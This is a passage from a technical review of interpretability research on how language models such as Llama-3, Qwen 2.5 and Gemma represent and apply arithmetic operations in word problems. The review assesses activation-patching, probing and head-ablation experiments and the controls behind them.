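- The operations match but the numbers differ, as in 5 + 3 and 11 + 7. The same two effects rose at layers 15 and 16, and the effect of patching MLP outputs peaked at layer 18.

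Other work on Llama-3 8B supports the later stages. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to all earlier positions except the start-of-text token, one layer at a time in the full model. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop in accuracy on every kind of plain arithmetic they tried, and blocking layer 16 reduced accuracy on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A - B + C and A - B - C, but they don't explain why. This may be related to the operation starting to arrive at layer 13 in the word problems, but that is a guess.

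The calculation seems to take several layers, so layer 18 is better understood as its start than as the point where the answer is complete. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* reports that a probe on last-position states first predicted more than half of the answers to word problems at layer 19. When Mamidanna and colleagues read the answer to A + B + C directly through the output matrix, it was clear only from around layer 24.

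The preprint does not state whether its layer numbers start at 0 or 1. Mamidanna and colleagues count from 0 and also place the arrival of operands at layers 15 and 16, which suggests that the preprint's numbering also starts at 0.

### From 5 + 3 into 11 - 7

The next test was the concrete patch from 5 + 3 into 11 - 7. The recombined answer is 11 + 7 = 18, the source's own answer is 8 and the recipient's own answer is 4.

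The log-probability of 18 began to rise when the patch was at layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and dropped at layer 15, where the source's operands start to arrive. The log-probability of 8 rose from layer 13 and levelled off near 0 (near certainty) by layer 18. The log-probability of 4 fell after layer 13. Cheng and colleagues report the same trends for other operations and in two Qwen models, at layers specific to each model.

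The brief rise of 18 is the most informative part of this result because it came at exactly the layers where the operation should have reached the last position without its numbers.

The early rise of 8 is harder to explain. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the arrival of the operation, but adding 11 and 7 gives 18, not 8. Perhaps 8 gained some of the probability that 4 lost. Or perhaps some information about the 5 and the 3 had already reached the last position by layer 13, so the patch carried more than the operation. Tracking an unrelated number, such as 9, would help distinguish these possibilities, but Cheng and colleagues mention no such comparison. A symbolic source rules out the second possibility because it contains no 5 or 3.

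The switch to 8 also doesn't show that the model has calculated 8 by layer 18. The patched state may contain only the operation, addition, and the numbers 5 and 3, which later layers can turn into 8. In the plain additions that Yan studied, patching the last position already transferred the source's answer at layer 16 (counting from 0), before the calculation begins according to Cheng and colleagues. Their evidence for layer 18 comes mainly from the MLP patches and the logit scores.

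### From x - y into 5 + 3

In the central test, the source was a symbolic problem whose answer is x - y, and the recipient was a concrete problem whose answer is 5 + 3. The recombined answer is 5 - 3 = 2, and the recipient's own answer is 8.

The log-probability of 2 began to rise with a patch at layer 13, peaked at layer 15 and then declined. The log-probability of 8 began to fall at layer 13, and the prediction flipped from 8 to 2 at layer 15. If the model calculated the 2, it combined the source prompt's subtraction with the recipient prompt's numbers.

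The result also suggests that in the source run, the model prepares for a token it will write later. Its next token is "x" whether the full answer is x - y or x + y, so it doesn't yet need the operation, but the state at layer 13 or 14 seems to carry subtraction already. Cheng and colleagues draw this conclusion, which holds as long as the rise in 2 comes from the operation and not from some other effect of the patch.

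Both numerical answers should become less likely with later patches, because the source state points more strongly to "x" and the recipient run has fewer layers left to retrieve the 5 and the 3. If the source run ends by giving "x" a probability of 0.99, a patch after the last layer leaves only 0.01 for all other tokens, so neither 2 nor 8 can have a log-probability above -4.6.

The decline after layer 15 is therefore not evidence against a transferred operation. It has a different cause from the decline of 18 in the previous test, where the patch transferred the source's numbers and 8 replaced 18 as the answer.

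It is less clear why 2 peaks at layer 15, one layer later than 18 did. One likely reason is that x and y do not produce a competing number, so patching them in does less harm at first than patching in another problem's operands. But a patch after layer 15 also erases whatever that layer has just copied from the recipient's 5 and 3, so the model must get both numbers in layer 16 or later to answer 2. This is surprising given how much plain arithmetic depends on attention in layer 15. The numbers in a story may take other routes through the model, which would fit the failure of Mamidanna and colleagues' cut-down model on word problems. The two studies may also number their layers differently, in which case there may be nothing to explain.

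### Other stories and operations

Cheng and colleagues ran the subtraction patch with closely matched stories and with randomly chosen ones, and described the effects as near-identical. This is good evidence that the patch does not depend on a shared topic or sentence structure. Their conclusion that the transfer is "template-invariant" is broader than the evidence, because one language model wrote all the templates and they are all short. The preprint also gives no figure for how similar the effects were.

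Patching in activations from symbolic multiplication and division problems also flipped the prediction in concrete addition problems. The multiplication result helps to exclude the possibility that the patch merely pushed the model towards small numbers. Such a patch could look successful for subtraction and division, which usually give smaller answers than addition, but multiplying 5 and 3 instead of adding them should raise the answer from 8 to 15. The appendix extends the test to concrete subtraction, multiplication and division problems, with consistent results.

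If both numbers are chosen at random from 1 to 50, only about 8% of pairs divide evenly, and about a quarter have a product of 1,000 or more, which is too large for Llama-3 to store as a single token. When the recombined answer is that large or is not a whole number, these patches have no single-token answer to track. The preprint does not explain whether the experiment excluded such cases or, if not, how they were scored.

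### The Qwen models

The same order of stages appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, but deeper in the network.

| Model | Total layers | Operation forms | Calculation begins | Depth at which the operation starts to form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 13-14 | 18 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 18-20 | 22-23 | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 29-32 | 36 | 60% |

In the symbolic-to-concrete patches, the probability of the recombined answer peaked at the layers where the operation forms, and the probability of the recipient's own answer fell sharply from the same stage. This replication across model families is useful because a quirk of Llama's training would not explain it. For the Qwen models, though, Cheng and colleagues describe only these changes in probability and do not say that the prediction flipped.

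The Qwen results are harder to interpret because Mamidanna and colleagues list Qwen among the model families that split numbers into single digits, and the preprint does not explain how multi-digit answers were scored.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* provides some independent support for the layers in Qwen 2.5 14B. It locates stages by measuring how similar the model's states are across problems. It places the boundary for the operation at layer 31, inside the range that Cheng and colleagues found. The numbers arrive at layer 37, one layer after the calculation supposedly begins. The two studies used different problems and may count layers differently, so a one-layer gap is not a serious conflict.

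The appendix also plots symbolic-to-concrete patches for two-operation problems, such as x + y - z. It covers both Qwen models but not Llama-3 8B, which solved few of these problems. Cheng and colleagues do not discuss these plots in the text, so their claims rest mainly on one-operation problems.

### What else could produce these curves

The shape of the curve for 2 does not by itself show that the patch transferred subtraction. If the patch only damaged the recipient run, the probability of 8 would fall at layers 13 to 15, and other tokens, including 2, would gain some of the lost probability. At later layers, that probability would shift to "x". The log-probability of 2 would then rise and fall without any subtraction.

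The flip from 8 to 2 is stronger evidence, because damage alone could cause it only by pushing 8 down to the level of an answer that previously had little support. Damage would also have to do this for subtraction, multiplication and division, each with a different recombined answer. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out requires the scores of other numbers, such as 1, 3 and 4.

"Flip" could also mean either that the recombined answer became the top token in the whole vocabulary or only that it overtook the recipient's own answer. Cheng and colleagues tracked those two answers but not "x", so the curves could cross even if "x" was more likely than both. The text and captions do not give the height of the peak. A peak log-probability of -0.1 would mean a probability of about 90% for the recombined answer, while -3 would mean only 5%.

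The average curves can also cross when only a few predictions have flipped. Suppose that in eight of ten pairs, the answer 8 still leads the answer 2 by 0.5 in log-probability, while in the other two pairs, 2 leads 8 by 4. On average, 2 is then ahead by 0.4, even though only two of the ten predictions changed. A success rate would show how many flipped. Yan gives one for plain addition, but the preprint's text and captions don't include one for the cross-prompt patches.

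### Controls and reporting

Some of the comparisons in the study serve as controls:

- The patches cover every layer, and the rise in the recombined answer begins at the layer that separate measurements had suggested.
- Closely matched and unrelated stories give similar results.
- Several source operations work, in several kinds of recipient problem.
- The concrete test distinguishes the recombined answer from the source's own answer.

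The first of these is a weaker control for damage than it looks. After a patch at layer 5, attention at later layers can still bring the recipient's operation to the last position, so the model may recover. After a patch at layer 14, the model has less opportunity to recover this way. A disturbance with no useful content could therefore also start to affect the output at around layer 13.

The preprint mentions no random vectors of matched length, no symbolic source with the same operation as the recipient, and no source that contains letters but requires no arithmetic. It also doesn't mention misleading cue words or a separate set of templates for confirming the layers. Tai's results for the same model show why random vectors matter. The study follows the subtraction answer after a subtraction patch and the multiplication answer after a multiplication patch. The comparison between operations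 is incomplete because the study does not report whether a subtraction patch also raises the multiplication answer. Shan's wrong-operation control suggests this could matter.

The text and captions also don't give confidence intervals for the cross-prompt curves or the number of pairs behind each one. With 150 template pairs for each pair of operations, an average could be fairly precise, but it could also hide large differences between templates. It is unclear whether Cheng and colleagues removed problems that the model got wrong. They used short problems and left out two-operation problems for Llama, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

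The prompts could matter too. In the behavioural tests, the model was told to give an expression for symbolic problems and an integer for concrete ones. The preprint does not give the prompts for the patching runs. If they used the same instructions, the patched state could also have carried the instruction to give an expression. That would help explain the later shift towards "x", but not why 2 overtook 8.

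A transferred operation is the most plausible explanation for the curves. The predicted answer changes with the source's operation, the effect begins at the expected layer, and it appears in two model families. But because controls are missing, it is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to the operation, or, without success rates, how reliably the patched model gives the recombined answer.

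The results are also limited to older, small models. Llama-3 8B came out in April 2024 and the Qwen 2.5 models in September 2024. The largest model that Cheng and colleagues patched has 14 billion parameters, and they cite computing costs as the reason for not testing larger ones. Their problems are all short and in English. The results don't show whether much more capable models form operations in the same way or at similar depths.

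### Whether anyone has repeated the test

No later study appears to have replicated the patch from letter problems into number problems. The closest follow-up, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, criticises the original for its synthetic one-step problems and restricted vocabulary. It uses longer problems and tests a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as well as two smaller models. It also reports sample sizes and computes confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. But it patches only between concrete problems, so it cannot test whether a model represents an operation similarly for letters and numbers.

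*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* patches activations between formats in Llama-3 8B, but its "symbolic" format is ordinary arithmetic with digits. When the model solved a calculation in words but failed it in digits, copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from the word prompt to the digit prompt corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The result is clear, but both prompts had the same correct answer and the patches covered layers from 16 onwards, so they may have carried the answer or a partly finished calculation.

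Outside arithmetic, *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model represents actions independently of their names. The experiment replaced the states at action and predicate tokens with averages across naming schemes. As a control, it assigned the same averages to the wrong actions. This control was necessary because the model stayed reasonably accurate even when every action received the same vector. Correctly matched averages still led to higher accuracy than shuffled ones. A similar control for word problems would shuffle the symbolic source states among the four operations and check whether the recombined answers lose their advantage.

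## Problems with several steps, written reasoning or irrelevant details

Cheng and colleagues' clearest results come from problems with one operation, where a single patch can replace the operation and a single token gives the result. Most GSM8K problems need several operations, and models usually solve them by writing out their reasoning. Both the extra operations and the written reasoning make it harder to predict one answer token from one patch.

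Suppose the source problem is "Ann has x stickers, gives away y and sells the rest for z dollars each. How much does she earn?" The answer is (x - y) × z. The recipient problem is "Ben has 8 stickers, buys 2 more and finds 3 more. How many does he have?" A patch could transfer both of the source problem's operations, one of them or neither.

| What the patch carries | Answer to Ben's problem |
|---|---|
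| Both operations | (8 - 2) × 3 = 18 |
| Subtraction only | 8 - 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Multiplication only | (8 + 2) × 3 = 30 |
| Neither | 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 |

An experimenter who tracks only the answers 18 and 13 would miss a patch that transferred only half the plan. Tracking every possible answer soon becomes impractical, because four basic operations allow 16 sequences for two steps and 256 for four, before counting different bracket placements. An answer of 30 would also be ambiguous, because the model may have added 8 and 2 at an earlier position, which a last-position patch does not change, and then applied Ann's final step to the total.

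Longer problems also leave fewer usable pairs. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) report that adding one step to the problems reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 24.1% to 6.8% when it had to answer directly. With written reasoning, accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 91.2%.

Written reasoning also complicates the test. If the model writes 40 tokens before giving Ben's answer, it makes about 40 further passes, each with a new last position. A patch at the end of the prompt directly changes only the state that produces the first of those tokens. Later passes can still attend to the unpatched question, where Ben buys stickers, so the model may still add. Alternatively, the patch may change the first few words, which may then lead the model to subtract. The text may then contain "8 - 2 = 6" before the final answer, so the model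 only has to copy the 6.

### Four stages in a larger model

Qu and Gomes worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and patched only between concrete problems. They expanded the two-stage account of Cheng and colleagues into four stages, which they illustrated with a GSM8K problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she makes.

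1. Schema abstraction: the names and other story details drop out, leaving one quantity produced, two quantities used up and a price for the remainder.
2. Operation planning: the model forms the plan (x - y - z) × u.
3. Operand binding: the numbers enter the plan, giving (16 - 3 - 4) × 2.
4. Computation: the model works out 18.

The letters belong to the description of the hypothesis. The model never sees a prompt that contains them.

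To locate the stages, Qu and Gomes took problems that the model had solved without written reasoning and recorded its state at every layer just before the final answer. They measured the cosine similarity between every pair of states. Some pairs came from the same template, meaning they shared a story outline and operations, and others came from different templates. The researchers used an automatic rule to find the layers where similarity fell unusually sharply. Separately, they trained probes to detect names, operators, numbers and the final answer, and tested them on templates left out of training.

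| Layer | Similarity between different templates | Similarity within a template | Probe results | Proposed stage completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Falls | Flat | Names fall from 0.78 to 0.53, near chance; operators rise | Schema abstraction |
| 36 | Falls | Flat | No clear change | Operation planning |
| 40 | Falls | Falls | Numbers rise from chance to 0.77 | Operand binding |
| 80 | Falls | Falls | Final answer reaches 0.93, from chance at layer 40 | Computation |

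The drop at layer 40 is the easiest to interpret. Two problems from one template have the same operations but different numbers, so their states should diverge once they encode the numbers. The probe also detects numbers at this layer.

Similarity between templates falls at layer 22, even though losing story details should tend to make different problems look more alike. Something that distinguishes the templates must therefore enter the state as the names leave it, and the rise in the operator probe suggests that this may be information about the operator. The model doesn't discard the names altogether. At a position just before the written reasoning starts, the name probe fell only to 0.68 at layer 22 and rose again at layer 40, presumably because the model needs the names to write about the story.

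The evidence for a planning stage at layer 36 comes mainly from patching, and the probes give no direct evidence for it. Qu and Gomes explain that they had no correct label to train on, because many equivalent formulas solve the same problem and the model may use any of them. On SVAMP, a set of shorter problems, the operator probe already reached 0.90 at layer 22, and it reached 0.98 from layer 36. For a short problem, knowing the operator is most of the plan, so planning may begin well before layer 23.

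### The planning test

For this test, Qu and Gomes paired each problem with a version containing an added clause that requires one more operation. For Janet's problem, the added clause might say that she also gives 2 eggs to a neighbour, which would change the answer from $18 to $14. They padded the original problem with a clause that requires no calculation, so that both had the same length. The model solved both problems in all 3,763 pairs, which came from 87 templates.

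One experiment used question-span patching, with the shorter problem as the source and the longer one as the recipient. At a chosen layer, the researchers replaced the states at every token of the problem statement, then let the model write its own reasoning and answer. They calculated the normalised effect from the log-probability of the longer problem's correct answer, $14 in the example. A value of 1 means the patch made $14 as unlikely as it is when the model reads the shorter problem. The effect was 1.00 before layer 22 and fell to 0.21 by layer 36.

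The high value at early layers is expected, because replacing every state in the question near the start of the network is almost the same as replacing the question. The evidence for planning comes from the layers where the effect disappears. By layer 36, most of the information that later positions use from the original question seems to have already reached them, including the fact that the problem requires an extra step.

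The measure tracks only the recipient's own answer, which a patch could make less likely just by damaging the model's computation. Tracking the source's answer, $18, would not have shown whether the patch transferred the source's plan or only its answer, because the two problems share their other numbers and applying the source's operations to the recipient's numbers also gives $18.

In their other experiment, Qu and Gomes ended both prompts with the same worked solution, which is complete for the shorter problem but omits a step that the longer one needs. After the shorter problem, the model should write the marker that introduces its final answer. After the longer one, it should continue reasoning. They copied the state at the last token of the solution from the shorter problem's run into the longer problem's run and measured how much more likely the marker became, which they treat as readiness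 to answer. The normalised effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36.

This is a clever way to test for a plan during written reasoning, because the text is identical in both runs and the model must compare it with the question. However, the marker is also the source run's next token, so a patch after the last layer would produce it automatically, just as a late patch from Ann's symbolic problem produces "x". The state at layer 36 might contain the full plan, or only the conclusion that the reasoning is finished. To reach that conclusion, the model must already have used some information about which operations the question needs, so the result still limits how late planning can happen.

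### The number-binding test

To find the layer at which the numbers enter the computation, Qu and Gomes patched activations between problems from the same template that differed only in their numbers. When they patched the question span in 1,387 pairs with written reasoning, the effect fell from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40.

When only the position just before the answer was patched, in 333 pairs that the model solved directly, the effect jumped from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. Replacing the attention output alone had an effect of 0.32 at layer 40 and almost none at the next layer, while replacing the MLP output did little until later. Attention at layer 40 therefore appears to bring the numbers to the answer position. A separate measurement at layer 39, with an effect of 0.62, suggests that some number information had left the question positions earlier, so the binding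 does not all happen in one layer.

### Why one curve falls and the other rises

The two kinds of patch have opposite curves because information moves from the question to the last position. Suppose attention copies Janet's numbers to the last position at layer 40. Replacing the question's states after layer 39 changes the answer, because attention at layer 40 then copies the replacement numbers. Replacing the states after layer 40 has much less effect, because the last position already has the original numbers.

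The order is reversed for a last-position patch. The source state does not contain its problem's numbers until layer 40, so copying it after layer 39 transfers little, but copying it after layer 40 can change the answer. The same exchange was cleaner in Yan's plain additions, where the switch was complete at a single layer.

A fall in the question-span curve does not by itself show that information has moved to the last position, because it could have moved to another position after the question, such as the instructions. A rise at the last position provides that evidence. In the planning test, the fall and the rise line up only approximately. The question-span effect starts to fall after layer 22, but readiness to answer rises mainly after layer 30. Some information may pass through intermediate positions, or the gap may reflect the different measures and prompts.

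The stages appeared in the same order in Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, and in Qwen 2.5 14B, but at different depths. Planning ended 45% of the way through Llama, 64% through Gemma and 65% through Qwen. Qu and Gomes also found a similar sequence outside mathematics when they tested Llama on questions about fictional families, which require following relations such as "mother" and "husband" from one person to another. Relation words were detectable by layer 22, and names on the correct chain began to stand out at layer 39. The model may therefore gather relations first and then the items they connect as a general process, with arithmetic as one case.

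### Adding an irrelevant clause

A word problem can include an irrelevant detail, as in "Ann has 8 stickers, 3 of them slightly torn, and gives away 2. How many does she have left?" The answer is 6, but a model might also subtract the torn stickers and answer 3. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding such details reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and took this as further evidence of pattern matching.

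The earlier dataset with such clauses was not public, so Qu and Gomes made a new one. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and they chose one that was irrelevant but plausible. They also wrote harmless clauses, some with the same number as the distracting clause and some with no digits. The table gives Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy.

| Added clause | With written reasoning | Answering directly |
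|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 24.1% |
| Harmless, no digits | 94.1% | 23.7% |
| Harmless, with a number | 89.8% | 17.4% |
| Irrelevant but distracting | 78.0% | 14.0% |

With written reasoning, the distracting clause lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a harmless clause containing the same number. A simple shortcut such as "use every number in the problem" would cause similar drops for both clauses, so most of the larger drop depends on what the distracting clause says. For Gemma, the distracting clause lowered accuracy by 30 points.

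To locate the failure, Qu and Gomes took 346 pairs in which the model solved the version with a harmless number but failed the distracting version. They patched the question states from the solved version into the failed one. The effect was 1.00 through layer 22 but fell to 0.10 by layer 36, so the patch had to come before the end of the planning band to make much difference. When the model answered directly, patching the answer position alone had almost no effect at layer 22 but an effect of 0.52 at layer 36.

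The numbers reach the answer position mainly at layer 40, so the failure seems to begin before operand binding. But calling it a planning failure depends on the earlier interpretation of layers 23 to 36. Deciding that torn stickers still count partly requires understanding the story, and the patch does not show whether the model misunderstood the story or understood it and planned badly.

### The attention heads involved

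Qu and Gomes next looked for attention heads that spread the effect of the distracting clause. In 720 failed solutions, they found the first sentence that used the irrelevant number and took its opening token as the target. They then estimated how much each head, by attending to the clause, made that token more or less likely:

head's score = sum over the clause's tokens of (attention to the token × effect of the copied information on the target's logit)

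In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads pushed towards the target and 134 pushed against it. Qu and Gomes then changed the strength of these heads throughout the written solution, either removing them by setting their outputs to zero or amplifying them by doubling their outputs.

| Heads changed | Accuracy after removal, on problems normally solved | Accuracy after amplification, on failed problems |
|---|---|---|
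| 134 that push against the distraction | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 163 that push towards it | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| All 297 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Similar number of random heads | 0.98 | 0.19 |

Amplifying the heads that counteract the distraction corrected about half of the failures, 32 percentage points more than random heads did. Random heads still corrected 19%, possibly because the model had only narrowly failed some problems and almost any change could reverse the result. The experiment covered only problems that the model had failed, so it does not measure how many correct answers the same change would make wrong.

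Amplifying the heads that push towards the distraction also recovered more failures than amplifying random heads, so the heads cannot be cleanly sorted into helpful and harmful ones. Qu and Gomes point out that the score measures only a head's direct effect on one token through one clause, whereas amplification changes everything the head does. Removing those heads also badly damages ordinary problem solving, so they must have other uses.

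The random heads are a weaker control than they could be, because they all came from outside layers 23 to 36. The 297 selected heads make up about a third of all the heads in those layers. Removing that many heads from one part of the network might cause serious damage whichever heads they were. Removing random heads from the same layers would test this.

Qu and Gomes provide some evidence that removing the selected heads damages planning specifically. They sampled 60 failed solutions for each set of heads, and two people labelled the errors without knowing which heads had been removed. Operations were wrong or missing in 91% of the failures with the selected heads removed, compared with 10% with random heads removed. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles across, and the model has to work out how long it takes to cover the whole city. The model planned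 correctly with random heads removed but answered 5,570 instead of 5,572. With the selected heads removed, it never multiplied by 42 and answered 398.

The recovery result is much less certain in the smaller models. In Gemma, amplifying the two groups of heads recovered 31% and 37% of the failures, compared with 22% for random heads. In Qwen, the figures were 26% and 24%, compared with 21%, and these differences are well within the margins of error. Qu and Gomes say recovery replicated in both models, but the Qwen result doesn't support this.

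### Orderly stages and wrong plans

A model can go through the same stages in the same order and still produce a wrong plan. In Ann's problem, it might form the plan "first number minus second minus third", bind 8, 3 and 2 to it and correctly calculate 3. As Qu and Gomes argue, a model can therefore be fragile even when its process is orderly.

If an irrelevant clause changes the model's plan, that is evidence against a strong form of symbolic abstraction, in which the model has a general procedure for deriving the right operation from the relations in any story. It is not evidence against the weaker claim that the model represents an operation separately from the numbers and then applies it, because the model could represent a wrong operation this way too.

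*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out that most fragility tests change several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether the model's core operation is unreliable or whether it lacks a surrounding skill, such as ignoring distractions. The patching results help separate these for one kind of distraction by placing the failure before the numbers arrive. Other rewordings could cause failures elsewhere. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) diagnoses errors after changes that preserve a problem's meaning, using patching and removing components. Qu and Gomes describe its focus as how such failures differ between model architectures.

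A symbolic source could test whether a wrong plan is abstract in this sense. The source might be "Ann has x stickers, y of them slightly torn, and gives away z", limited to cases where the model wrongly writes x - y - z. The recipient could be a problem about Ben with the numbers 8, 2 and 3, whose own answer is 13. The patch would change the answer to 3 if it carried the wrong plan, or to 5 if it carried the correct plan, "first minus third". An answer of 3 would be evidence that the model represented an abstract operation but failed to derive the right one.

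### Copying states from written reasoning

Experimenters can also copy a state from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model has to answer directly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this for GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied the state at one token of the written reasoning to the last position of the direct-answer prompt for the same problem, at the same layer, and then let the model continue.

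Llama solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with written reasoning. At least one patch led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems, including many where the original reasoning had failed. This rate is less impressive given the number of attempts per problem. A solution of 150 tokens, patched at half of the 32 layers, gives 2,400 attempts. Average success rates for individual layers ranged from 18.2% to 32.7%.

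The patched model often succeeded by starting to reason in writing again. When it wrote a full solution, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. Patching in states from the first quarter of the written reasoning worked best, even though the model had completed little of the calculation by then. When the model had enough room to write, patching at the best single combination of early token and layer recovered up to 80% of the problems.

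These results suggest that many patches carried a tendency to reason step by step rather than a solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length preserved only 20.7% of the successes, so general disturbance explains a minority of them. Random vectors carry no tendency to reason in writing, so a better control for that explanation is a state taken from written reasoning about a different problem.

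Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, included this control in a small study of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 SVAMP problems. Their method copies attention-head outputs from each token of the written reasoning into the direct-answer run, at the position just after "The answer is". Patching single heads had little effect, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, chose the three best heads for each group and patched the chosen heads together, about 12 per problem.

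They measured the correct answer's margin, which is the logit of its first token minus the highest logit of any other token. Margin recovery is the share of the difference in margin between the direct-answer and written-reasoning runs that the patch closes. They also measured the divergence between the patched model's probabilities for all tokens and those in the written-reasoning run. A divergence of 0 means the two are identical.

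| Source of the patched head outputs | Mean margin recovery | Divergence from the written-reasoning run |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0.387 |
| Same problem | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| Different problem | 0.096 | 0.259 |
| Random activations | -0.003 | 0.402 |

Random activations recovered none of the margin and slightly increased the divergence. The comparison somewhat favours the real activations, because the search had several real versions of each head's output to select from, one for each part of speech, but only one random version.

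The patch from a different problem recovered about half as much of the margin as the same-problem patch and reduced the divergence almost as much, so much of the overall shift did not depend on the particular story or numbers. Dura and colleagues interpret this as partly reusable support for reasoning, but the shift could also partly reflect general features of how the model answers after a written solution.

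The averages are uncertain because they come from 32 problems and individual margin recoveries ranged at least from -0.31 to 0.93. The model's written reasoning was wrong on about a third of the problems, so a closer match to that run was not always an improvement. Both measures cover only the first token of the answer.

The results of removing the selected heads are also mixed. With written reasoning, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0% after Dura and colleagues removed the heads chosen by divergence from same-problem patches. It fell to 12.5% when they removed heads chosen by the same measure using random activations, and to 37.5% when they removed randomly chosen heads. Some of the selected heads may therefore matter for producing any sensible answer. Removing the heads chosen with same-problem patches also reduced accuracy on bare equations, such as 28 - 15, from 34.4% to 9.4%.

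The cross-problem patches do not test whether an operation transfers, because Dura and colleagues chose the other problem at random and measured only the recipient's correct answer. When a subtraction problem supplies the states for an addition problem, a transferred operation should make the correct answer less likely and the recombined answer more likely. Averaging such pairs with pairs that share an operation could hide the effect. The experiment would test whether the operation transfers if it separated the two kinds of pair and tracked the recombined answer.

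## Whether the patch carried a procedure, a label or an answer

Suppose that copying the state from Ann's problem (x - y) into Ben's problem (8 + 2) reliably makes the model answer 6, and that every control gives the expected result. Because Ann's problem contains no numbers, the patch can't have supplied the answer 6, so something in the patched state must have made the model subtract. That could be just a label meaning "subtract".

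### A label that selects a routine

On this reading, the model has a few built-in arithmetic routines, and the state at the last position only selects one of them. A label that identifies one of four operations needs just two bits of information. The selected routine then fetches the two numbers, takes them in the order they appear in the story, and calculates.

Much of the evidence from Cheng and colleagues fits this reading. They tracked the operation through tokens such as "+" and "add", which are names for operations. In the templates they print, the quantities always appear in the order the expression uses them, as in x - y or x ÷ y, so a routine that takes the first number and then the second is always right. Their two-operation expressions, such as x - y + z, have no brackets, so two labels applied from left to right would be enough.

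A transferable label would still be a real finding. The model would have to form it separately from any numbers, and a label formed from a story about letters would have to work in a story about numbers. But it would leave open several abilities that people usually associate with symbolic reasoning:

- Variables are places that any quantity can fill. A label names an operation but has no places for its operands.
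- Ordered roles determine which quantity does what. In "Ann gives away x of her y stickers", the model has to subtract the first quantity from the second.
- Composition uses the result of one operation as an input to another, as in x - (y × z).

### Calculation by many narrow rules

Even if the model selects subtraction abstractly, the routine that carries it out may not be a general method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied plain prompts such as "226 - 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama-3 8B. They looked at individual neurons in the MLP blocks. Each neuron has an activation, which depends on the block's input, and a fixed vector that the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to that activation:

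MLP output = sum over neurons of (activation × fixed vector)

When Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time, few had a large effect. In the middle and later layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Most of these neurons respond to a narrow numerical pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even operand or to a particular remainder. They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to types like these.

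A simplified example shows how such neurons can produce an exact answer. Suppose that for 226 - 68, one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results from 140 to 160, and a third promotes results ending in 8. All three promote 158 but only two promote 168, so 158 scores highest even though no single neuron computed it.

Switching off all the neurons of one type supports this account. On prompts that matched the type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. The drop was partial, as one would expect if several types of neuron contribute to each answer.

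Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a memorised table and an algorithm. Enough heuristics could amount to an algorithm, because a complete set of detectors for ranges and last digits would identify every result exactly. The model's set is less reliable than that. On problems it got wrong, at least as many neurons matched the prompt as on problems it got right, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less. The classification also depends on which patterns the researchers looked for, and they warn that models which read numbers one digit at a time may calculate differently.

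These findings concern a later stage, so they are compatible with an abstract choice of operation. In Llama-3 8B, the symbolic patch begins to work at layer 13, and the neurons that produce the answer are in layers 16 and above. A neuron that detects subtractions with results between 150 and 180 depends on both the operation and the numbers. About 45% of the neurons that matter for one operation don't matter for the other three, so a patch that changes the operation should also change which neurons contribute.

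The small causal model, answer = O(a, b), doesn't specify how the network calculates O. A collection of narrow rules satisfies the equation wherever it gives the right result. Comparing errors would be a further check on the patch. If the patch selects the network's ordinary subtraction routine, the patched network should tend to fail on the same pairs of numbers that it gets wrong in ordinary subtraction problems.

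### When a patch can supply the answer

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied the same kind of neuron to test whether three Llama models calculate in the same way in ordinary notation, Python code and word problems with numbers. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. The lists overlapped most, relative to their length, when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged the calculation, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

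The patch copied the shared neurons' activations from a format that Llama-3 8B solved into one that it failed. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while patching random neurons corrected almost none. But both runs had the same correct answer, so the patch could simply have supplied it.

Many of the copied neurons carry information about the result. In ordinary notation, the shared addition neurons have more than four times as many labels for patterns in the result as for patterns in a single operand. If their activations together indicate a result "between 150 and 180, ending in 8", copying them is close to copying the answer, 158.

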